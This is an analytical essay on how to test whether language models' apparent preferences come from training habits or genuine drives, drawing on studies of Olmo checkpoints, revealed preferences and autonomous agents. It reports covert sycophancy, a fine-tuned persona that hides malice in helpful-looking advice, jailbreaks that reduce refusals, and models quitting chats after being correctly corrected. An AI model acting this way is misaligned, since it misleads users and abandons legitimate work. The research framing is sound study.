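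Choosing a comparison activity that the base model persists with equally can prevent most of this problem. Training that affects both activities equally will then leave them equal on either scale, so a gap in the trained model must mean that training affected them differently. The base rates of 0.41 and 0.40 come close to this. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives a stricter rule of thumb, that researchers shouldn't interpret an interaction smaller than both main effects, which here are the average effects of training and of activity. The residual in the invented example narrowly fails this test because the base model already leaned slightly toward puzzles.

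### Adjusting for habits with a regression

Instead of suppressing the habits, the experimenter could let them occur, record them, and adjust for them statistically. A regression can use every turn:

$$\ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t} = \alpha_t + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 SA + \gamma_1 O_{t-1} + \gamma_2 L_{t-1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the chance that a model still on the activity continues at turn $t$. $S$ is 1 for the RL-trained model and 0 for the base model, and $A$ is 1 for puzzles and 0 for recipes. $O_{t-1}$ records whether the previous message contained an offer, and $L_{t-1}$ is the length of that message. Each turn has its own constant $\alpha_t$, so stopping can be more common at some turns than at others. The coefficient $\beta_3$ corresponds to the residual, in log-odds per turn.

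*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this type of model, without the terms for offers and length, to 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an LLM could eat one marshmallow and end the run, or wait and eventually receive two. The LLMs ate early in 17.6% of runs, and more than a third of those runs ended at the first step. A single count at the end would not have shown this timing. The prompt explained the rules and the reward, so the experiment is a precedent for the method but not evidence about free choice.

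The most familiar adjustment for length comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two models gave the better answer. The judge favors long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression with a term for the difference in length, then sets that term to zero to estimate how often a model would win if the answers were equally long. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rankings agreed better with human votes.

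The method needs some comparable cases. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how good its shorter answers would be, so the regression has to extrapolate. A comparison between training stages could easily have this problem. If the RL-trained model ends nearly every message with an offer and the base model almost never does, the regression can't separate the effect of offers from the effect of training.

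### Over-adjustment

Offers and length are things the model does during the session, so a preference for puzzles might affect them. Adjusting for them could then remove the preference along with the habits, and more data wouldn't solve this problem.

Suppose a model likes puzzles and shows it by adding extra hints and bonus clues. It writes elaborate messages on 60% of puzzle turns and 20% of recipe turns. Whatever the activity, it continues it 90% of the time after an elaborate message and 50% of the time after a plain one. It therefore continues with puzzles on $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$ of turns and with recipes on 58%. But the gap is zero among elaborate messages alone and among plain ones alone, so a regression that adjusts for elaboration would show no preference for puzzles.

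The same numbers would appear if the model had no preference and had simply learned from SFT data to write elaborate puzzles, because the regression contains no information about why the messages are long. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a similar limit with human judges. The better answers were also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the calculation couldn't separate a bias toward length from a response to real quality.

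Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the general problem with an imaginary class meant to increase voting. If researchers control for students' interest in politics, measured after the class, they compare students who stayed uninterested despite taking it with students who were uninterested and didn't take it. The first group is probably harder to persuade, so the class can appear to reduce voting. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 controlled for or selected on something measured after the treatment.

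Discarding puzzle sessions that contain an offer would be the same mistake, since it keeps an unusual subset of the trained model's sessions. Comparing only the sessions with a usable answer, as suggested earlier for Rosser and Lee's results, carries some of this risk too, so the experimenter should also publish the result for all sessions.

Over-adjustment can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. In the simulation, education raised the risk but also reduced smoking, which partly offset the increase. The total effect was an increase of 2 percentage points, and adjusting for smoking inflated the estimate to 13. Similarly, if a model that likes puzzles makes each one longer, and long puzzles bring a session to a natural end sooner, adjusting for puzzle length would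 exaggerate how much the preference increases persistence.

Smit and colleagues also note that adjustment isn't an error when the researcher only wants the part of an effect that doesn't pass through the adjusted variable. That is a fair description of the residual. But the adjustment still requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the habit and the outcome. For example, a playful tone early in a session might produce both more offers and more puzzles, and the adjustment would then introduce its own bias.

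### Suppressing the habits by experiment

When the experimenter bars offers and caps length in every session, neither offers nor length can depend on how much the model likes the activity or on the tone of the conversation. The comparison then estimates what *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment with an intermediate variable held constant. Suppressing the habits is therefore better than using a regression to calculate what remains without them.

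The experimenter should suppress habits with software where possible. A program can delete offers of help before the next turn and cut every message to the same length, which works even for a base model that wouldn't follow an instruction. To remove the user, the experimenter can present the session as one writer's notes, using the same format for both models.

Instructions are a less reliable way to remove a trained habit. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train small instruction-tuned models toward a "feeling" or a "thinking" personality, then gave a trained model and its original the same opposing instruction. In one task, the models chose between two machines, one of which they had seen working less often. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time, and the version trained toward feeling chose it 31.3% of the time.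 When both were instructed to prefer thinking, the figures were 78.6% and 66.3%. The instruction narrowed the gap from 43 points to 12.3, so the trained tendency was weaker but still there.

In a choice between lotteries, however, the instruction more than cancelled the effect of training. The same feeling-trained model took the riskier option 69.7% of the time without the instruction and 24.4% with it. The original model, without any instruction, took it 54.5% of the time. Across 138 comparisons with opposing prompts, the trained shift kept its direction in 73.9% and reversed in the rest. Telling a model never to be helpful could likewise make it reluctant to help rather than neutral, and the experimenter might mistake that reluctance for the absence of a preference.

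Any method of suppressing the habits also changes the situation. A cap of 60 tokens might cut off the graded hints that made a puzzle worth writing, which would be an accidental devaluation test. If the model's preference is for puzzling somebody, removing the user makes that preference impossible to satisfy. So a drop from 0.16 to 0.08 could mean either that the habits produced half of the gap by themselves or that they provided the conditions a real preference needed.

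Changes that affect the model's role could be especially disruptive. In the marshmallow task, Bogdanov and colleagues found that a model's odds of eating at any given step were more than eight times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult. Giving the writer of the notes a new role could therefore have a much larger effect than a residual of 0.08.

Suppressing one habit at a time shows which change matters. Testing all eight combinations of the three suppressions would take 38,400 sessions at 1,200 per group, so it makes sense to start with each one alone. If the residual falls only when the user is removed, an audience may be part of what drives the model. If it falls only under the length cap, the experimenter can raise the cap until a complete puzzle with hints fits with room to spare.

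It also helps to know how strong each habit is before the free-choice period. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in experiments on people, measuring something after the treatment can bias the result, while measuring it beforehand can prime people to respond differently. With a model, the experimenter can avoid both problems by measuring its habits in separate sessions, because the model won't remember those sessions.

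### Patterns across stages

Each residual compares two checkpoints, but the experimenter can calculate one for every stage, with and without the habits. The pattern in each row of the table will be clear only if the groups are large enough.

| Pattern | What it would support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence is high in the base model, equal for puzzles and recipes, and similar at later stages | Continuation of the text | Replace the ten earlier items with a one-line note |
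| Persistence with both rises equally at SFT or preference training, and the rise disappears under suppression | Assistant habits | Suppress each habit alone |
| Persistence with both rises equally at RL, and the rise remains under suppression | General long effort | Compare with the length of the model's attempts during training |
| A puzzle gap appears, but only with habits free | Habits specific to puzzles, or a preference that acts through them | Relax the length cap, or restore the user |
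| A puzzle gap appears at SFT and remains under suppression | A habit from particular SFT data, or a preference | Search the data, remove likely sources and retrain |
| A gap appears at RL and remains, for sums as well as puzzles | A taste for checkable tasks, or reward-seeking | Change the model's beliefs about its grader |
| A gap appears at RL and remains, for puzzles only | A residual preference for puzzles | Run the tests for a drive, and repeat the RL |
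| The base model has a puzzle gap and the trained model has the same one | A tendency from text prediction, with a residual near zero | Run the tests for a drive on both models |
| The base model has a puzzle gap and the trained model doesn't | Post-training has weakened or hidden the tendency | Test the trained model without its chat template |

No row supports a drive by itself, because a residual preference still has to pass the tests for one.

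### The unlisted habit

A skeptic can always argue that the residual comes from a habit nobody thought to suppress. That suspicion is reasonable, because nobody would have thought to look for most of the accidental habits that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3.

The skeptic's habit has to meet strict conditions, though. It must be more common with puzzles than with recipes, because the comparison between the two would remove a general habit. It must also have grown stronger during training, and it must appear even without offers, long messages or a user.

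The experimenter can also calculate how strong an unmeasured habit would have to be to explain the residual. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* describes sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumed influence of an unmeasured factor to see how the conclusion changes. Suppose the base model lacks the habit. If the habit raises the trained model's chance of reaching the tenth turn by $b$, and the share of sessions containing it is $d$ higher for puzzles than for recipes, it contributes $b \times d$ to the residual. To explain a residual of 0.08, a habit that raises the chance by 40 percentage points must be 20 points more common in puzzle sessions than in recipe sessions. One that raises it by 10 points must be 80 points more common, and one that raises it by less than 8 points can't explain the whole residual.

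A habit that common should be easy to notice. Two coders could read 100 puzzle sessions and 100 recipe sessions, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and list every difference between the two sets other than the subject. The experimenter can then suppress these candidate habits in new sessions. This search can make the objection less plausible but can't refute it, because several weak habits could still add up and some might leave no visible trace in the text.

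More comparison activities narrow the possibilities further. Riddles share the playful tone of word puzzles, sums share the checkable answers, and numbered lists of facts share the layout. If the model persists more with anagrams than with any of these, the unlisted habit must be specific to anagrams.

A skeptic might still say that training gave the model a habit of writing anagrams. If the tendency fails the tests for a drive, the skeptic is right and the residual was a trained default. If it passes, the only objection left is that the drive came from training, which is the argument from origin again.

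Unlisted habits can also hide a preference. If SFT taught a model to present puzzles in sets of ten and then say goodbye, it might end puzzle conversations sooner than recipe conversations, and the residual would understate any preference for puzzles. An experimenter who looks for missing habits only when the residual is positive will tend to explain away real preferences and accept a residual of zero even when a habit is hiding one.

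## Preferences found in finished models

Several studies have found apparent preferences in finished assistants, and some of these might be residual preferences. None of the studies tested one model at successive stages of training, so an assistant habit could still explain the results. In most cases, comparing Olmo checkpoints would help to decide between the two explanations.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to do what it had chosen, whereas much of the earlier work had only asked models what they would prefer.

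### Aversion to tedious tasks

In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. Three were creative: writing metaphors, inventing joke expansions of acronyms and writing crossword clues, which are close to the word puzzles discussed here. Each model made 900 choices.

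A model that simply avoided long outputs would choose the shorter version of everything. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and kind of task,

$$P(\text{chose shorter}) = \sigma(a + b\log_2 T)$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes. They averaged each curve over the same range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. The difference was usually positive, so models avoided extra tedious work more than extra creative work of the same length. It also grew with general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure could be chance (p = 0.10).

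The comparison activity is useful here because a general habit of writing at length, or of saving tokens, would affect both kinds of task. Wang and colleagues add that developers have no commercial reason to make models dislike tedious work, since many customers want to delegate it.

Accuracy might still explain the result. A temperature conversion, unlike a metaphor, has a correct answer. A model that gets each conversion right 99% of the time gets all 80 right in about 45% of attempts and all 160 in about 20%. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers could have taught models to favor work they can finish without a mistake. But models rarely choose the length of a task during training, and the most capable models, which presumably make the fewest mistakes, showed the strongest aversion. A tedious task that is almost impossible to fail, such as copying one word 80 or 160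 times, would test this explanation.

The aversion could also come from human writing, which is full of complaints about dull work. When Nahum and colleagues asked a model to rate its motivation to count to a billion, it gave a low rating and explained it as a person would, citing the "repetitive and time-intensive nature" of the task.

An experimenter could give Olmo 3 Base a plain transcript in which a worker picks one of two lists, and compare the probabilities of the two choices. If Base already favors the short list more when the work is tedious, text prediction is probably the source. If that difference first appears in the RL-Zero versions trained on math or code, training for accuracy is the more likely source. The experimenter would need to show each pair in both orders, because base models nearly always pick the first option. Finished models have this problem too. In another of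 Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

### Leisure questions and contemplative essays

Wang and colleagues also asked each model for 20 essays, with complete freedom over topic, format and style. Llama 3.3 70B labeled the tone of each essay. It labeled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative", while the next most common label, "whimsical", applied to 19. Memory and attention were the most frequent themes, and silence and stillness were also common.

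The researchers then had Llama 3.3 70B turn such essays into casual questions that might have prompted them. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special. They compared 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, followed by requests for concept explanations and troubleshooting. All 20 models avoided product recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between the top and bottom categories was usually large enough that a model would pick the top one in about 97% of direct choices.

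The leisure result is partly circular. A model that readily writes a certain kind of essay will probably also pick the question that calls for one. The choice shows that the tendency extends to a second situation, but in both situations the model may be favoring what it writes most easily. The preference may also depend on who wrote the questions, since a model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. Testing contemplative questions written by people and troubleshooting questions written by a model would separate the effect of authorship from the effect of subject.

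The contemplative tone seems to weaken when the format changes. When the same models had free time with a terminal, web access and a way to end the session, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as Mandelbrot sets, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. This suggests that part of the preference for contemplation comes from being asked to write, though the test isn't quite fair, because a terminal encourages programming just as a blank page encourages essays.

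### Whether training explains these preferences

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. They argue that a model trained to be helpful should prefer the questions people really ask, and that a model trained heavily on code should prefer troubleshooting to abstract reflection. They see no obvious reason why training would make the models dislike real estate and retail tasks. But they acknowledge that without base models they can't test which preferences come from pretraining, or which parts of post-training might produce the rest.

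This is a better argument that a preference wasn't trained deliberately than that it didn't come from training at all. Nobody wanted Tülu 3 to write "I hope it is correct", and almost nothing in Olmo's preference data looked like giving in to a user, but training produced both habits. A preference with no matching objective could have arisen in the same way.

A more specific possibility is character training, which gives an assistant a certain personality and can change which tasks it chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured task choices in versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, poetic, loving and so on. The preferences of one version, which had learned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, correlated at −0.14 with the original model's. Its training was about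 how to give advice, but its task choices changed too. An assistant trained to sound curious and thoughtful might likewise pick thoughtful questions.

Ten providers presumably don't all train the same character, so it's odd that so many models share this taste. The models may have learned it from each other's output. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) suggests this explanation for another shared habit, denying feelings. A model that nobody trained to deny having feelings may have learned to do so from text written by models that were trained to.

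Habits of style could then exaggerate a mild shared tendency. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that models' writing is much more uniform than people's, and an argument that current preference training penalizes variety. If a base model wrote contemplatively 30% of the time and divided the rest equally among four other tones, the formula for general narrowing would raise the contemplative share to 86% at $k = 6$, without any new preference for contemplation.

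The essay experiment is easy to repeat on Olmo by sampling essays from every checkpoint and building a new set of leisure questions from each checkpoint's essays. If Base also favors questions built from its essays, whatever they are about, the preference is mostly for familiar text. If contemplation first appears at SFT, the experimenter can remove contemplative answers from the SFT data and retrain.

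Wang and colleagues also found that models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy and suggest it may be a less obvious form of the open flattery that earlier models learned from human feedback. Olmo's ordinary sycophancy rose sharply at DPO. If the avoidance also rises there, and falls when the experimenter swaps DPO's winning and losing answers, it is probably the same habit.

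### Agents without an assigned task

Wang and colleagues' forced choices always required the model to do something. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* comes closer to a free-choice period because its agents had no assigned task. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google each ran three times, with ten cycles per run, and the 18 runs fell into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
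|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 and o3 every time, Grok 4 once | o3 invented a search algorithm based on ants and wrote code to simulate it |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 twice, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 once each | Gemini predicted its own next action and was wrong |
| Philosophizing about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 every time, Gemini twice, Sonnet and Grok once each | Opus considered the Ship of Theseus and decided that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation |

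Three matching runs could have more ordinary causes than a stable character. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.2, which leaves little room for variation. The agents also passed notes from each cycle to the next, so a whole run could follow from the first idea. Low temperature can't be the full explanation, though, because Grok ran at temperature 0 and still showed each pattern once.

The prompt required the models to choose something to explore, and it probably influenced their choice of topics as well. It told them that they "exist in cycles" and have a database of memories, which makes their own existence an obvious topic for models given no other material. The human operator contributed too. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator mentioned seeing "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic.

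The projects look like the habit of returning to a task, continuing when there is no user. The study attributes GPT-5's and o3's behavior to strong training to finish tasks and produce something. Its most likely explanation for all three patterns is training data and architecture.

To test this, an experimenter could run Olmo's Think checkpoints under the original prompt and under a neutral one that mentions neither exploration nor the model's existence. If the philosophy disappears under the neutral prompt, it came from the original prompt. Projects that appear under both prompts and get longer during RL would suggest a tendency toward long effort. What the model writes about would be weak evidence by itself, because the subject also changed between checkpoints when copies of Olmo talked to each other.

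### Stated preferences and effort

One might expect a model to work harder for something it cares about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven instruction-tuned models. Each model first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a given number of giant pandas or people of a given nationality, or passing a policy. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the others.

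The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

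The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models did no better work when they could save 1,000 human lives than in a contest with nothing at stake.

The models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did. Urging a model to make its best effort produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2%. The models also responded to the outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their text won only 40.5% of comparisons with text from a version of the prompt that named no outcome. Text written for a preferred outcome didn't beat text from the ordinary prompt, although the models had room to improve, since urging them to make their best effort easily beat the same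 prompt.

Everything that changed the models' effort resembles something post-training teaches, such as following instructions, playing a role or avoiding harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because models had probably learned to oppose them. Trained defaults, rather than the preferences models express in choices, seem to control effort here. But a drive toward puzzles is a disposition toward an activity, so a model might keep making unwanted anagrams even if it writes no better when its work would benefit pandas.

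Two other studies found that models' stated preferences matched their behavior. The designs differ enough that this isn't really a contradiction.

| Study | What the model evaluated | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Outcomes, by choosing between pairs | Quality of work when success would bring about the outcome | No effect |
| Nahum and colleagues | Tasks, by rating its motivation | Choices between tasks, and quality of work on each | Ratings predicted choices, and quality to a moderate degree |
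| Tagliabue and Dung | Topics, by naming what it would like to discuss | Which letters it read in a virtual building | A match in two of three models |

In their choice experiment, Nahum and colleagues told the model to do the task it picked, but stopped the output once it had chosen. They therefore compared two judgments of the same task description, and both could draw on the same associations. The link between ratings and quality was measured across different tasks, so it may partly reflect ability. Models gave low ratings to tasks they judged themselves unable to do, and they would probably do those badly anyway. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same.

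Nahum and colleagues changed the incentive for a fixed task and got results closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising a model $1,000 raised its reported motivation, but the encouraging prompts had mixed effects on performance. Only the discouraging prompts, which described the work as futile or meaningless, reliably changed performance.

Post-training may also have broken a link between preference and effort that base models have, since human writers often try harder when they care about the prize. The experimenter could test this by presenting the competition to Olmo 3 Base as a plain document about a writer, then repeating it at each later checkpoint. If the prize's effect on effort fades after SFT, that would mean assistant training had separated the two.

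Tagliabue and Dung studied free exploration in Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, and the answers depended somewhat on the wording of the question. Opus 4 often wrote about liminal spaces and bioluminescence when invited to talk about anything, but mostly about consciousness and understanding when asked what it would most like to discuss.

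Each model then moved among four rooms of letters from imaginary users. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests, and the other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. A model reading at random would take 25% of its letters from each room.

| Model | Free exploration | Favorite room costs most | Favorite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
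| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

The figures are the share of letters from the room matching the model's interests, averaged over ten sessions per condition. Opus 4's preference survived a cost, which is one of the tests for a drive, but the cost was very small. Entering the favorite room cost 20 coins out of a gift of 200, the coins bought nothing else, and Opus 4 had at least 128 left where the researchers recorded a final balance. Sonnet 4's preference almost disappeared under the same conditions. When rooms paid coins instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly entered and left the room of criticism, which paid the most.

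Loops are a problem here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually concluded, wrongly, after five or six minutes that it had read everything, and then only waited. Sonnet 4 sometimes stopped reading and wrote one diary entry after another about its sense of completion. If interest had been measured by time spent in each room, both behaviors would have counted as interest.

The experiment also has no room that separates a particular interest from a general liking for philosophical letters. The researchers could add one by giving Opus 4 the letters they wrote for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interests. If Opus 4 read those just as readily, its own stated interests would explain little.

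The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Claude 4 models can't be attributed to a training stage, because the models aren't checkpoints from one training run. Outside researchers don't have earlier Claude checkpoints, so they would have to repeat the experiment on Olmo to compare stages. Olmo's base model could be tested with a plain story about a visitor choosing which letters to open.

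### Preferences that belong to a character

Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a task. For new tasks, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

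The probe's weights define a direction in the network's internal state. When the researchers pushed Gemma's state along this direction for one task and against it for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the push reduced this to about 1%. The direction therefore affects Gemma's choices as well as predicting them. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

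The researchers then gave Gemma other roles, including a mathematician and an evil character. When Gemma played its default role as an assistant, the probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below harmless ones. When it played the evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points above. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but a probe fitted only to the assistant's choices still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. So the two characters seem to share part of the mechanism that represents a task as good, while the role determines which tasks are represented that way.

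Pushing along the direction for a harmless task made Gemma's evil character choose that task, against its instructions. This doesn't fit the idea that the direction only makes Gemma obey the role it was given. The probe also carried over to the fine-tuned versions of Llama, whose characters were trained into the weights and needed no description in the prompt.

These results make an internal signal for puzzles weaker evidence than it sounds, because a preference can control a model's choices and still depend on one line of text. In one test, Gilg and colleagues changed a single sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated by a subject or found it dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that subject then got the largest boost of the 50 tasks.

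Post-training makes the assistant the default role, so its preferences appear without any prompt. A preference could therefore pass the other tests for a drive and still belong only to the assistant, so the experimenter also has to vary the role. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all the roles and found no clear sign of one.

Characters may be more separate in larger models. When the researchers compared Qwen's default assistant with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, probes fitted to one gave essentially no information about the other.

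Comparing stages could show whether the shared mechanism existed before post-training. The experimenter would fit a probe to the finished Olmo model and apply it to Base while Base reads stories about characters with different tastes. If the probe follows each character's tastes, post-training probably gave the assistant its preferences by using a mechanism that already existed. If it doesn't, training may only have changed the relevant direction, so the experimenter should also fit a new probe to Base before concluding that the mechanism is missing.

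### Choosing to leave

Persistence depends on when a model stops, but a chat model usually can't end a conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways to let open models leave: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase that does the same, and an inserted question asking whether the model wants to leave. Three models were tested, each taking over the assistant's side of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

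The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates were inflated because another model had written the earlier replies, which could make leaving up to four times as common, and because about 22% of the exits through the inserted question were false. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate rates from 0.06% to 7%.

Leaving is an interesting candidate because, as the researchers point out, developers do not directly train models to do it. Leaving and refusing often occurred separately, which suggests that leaving isn't just another form of refusal. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing the request. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, reduced refusals in two Qwen models but tended to make leaving more common. Across many models, the refusal rate didn't predict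 how often a model left.

Leaving could still be a side effect of training. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and models also left when users asked for harmless role play. Ensign and colleagues suggest that role play resembles a jailbreak. If so, leaving is a trained reaction to that surface resemblance. The large differences between exit methods are also evidence against a stable preference for leaving, which should not depend so much on the type of exit.

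To find out where a model's tendency to leave conversations comes from, an experimenter could give Olmo checkpoints a phrase that ends the chat. The base model would get a chat log in which either speaker can leave. It may well leave after an insult, since people leave online arguments. If exits after a polite correction first appear at SFT or DPO, assistant training is the more likely cause of those exits.

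An exit would also improve the puzzle session, because the experimenter would no longer have to guess whether a long goodbye counts as stopping. The experimenter should use at least two kinds of exit and offer the same ones after recipes, to see whether the model leaves recipes sooner. Even when a model clearly exits, the reason may not be a preference. In Wang and colleagues' sessions with a terminal, weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early. In one of Tagliabue and Dung's sessions, Opus 4 announced that its exploration was over and then returned empty messages. The experimenter can check for confusion by reopening a copy of the session and asking for one more puzzle.
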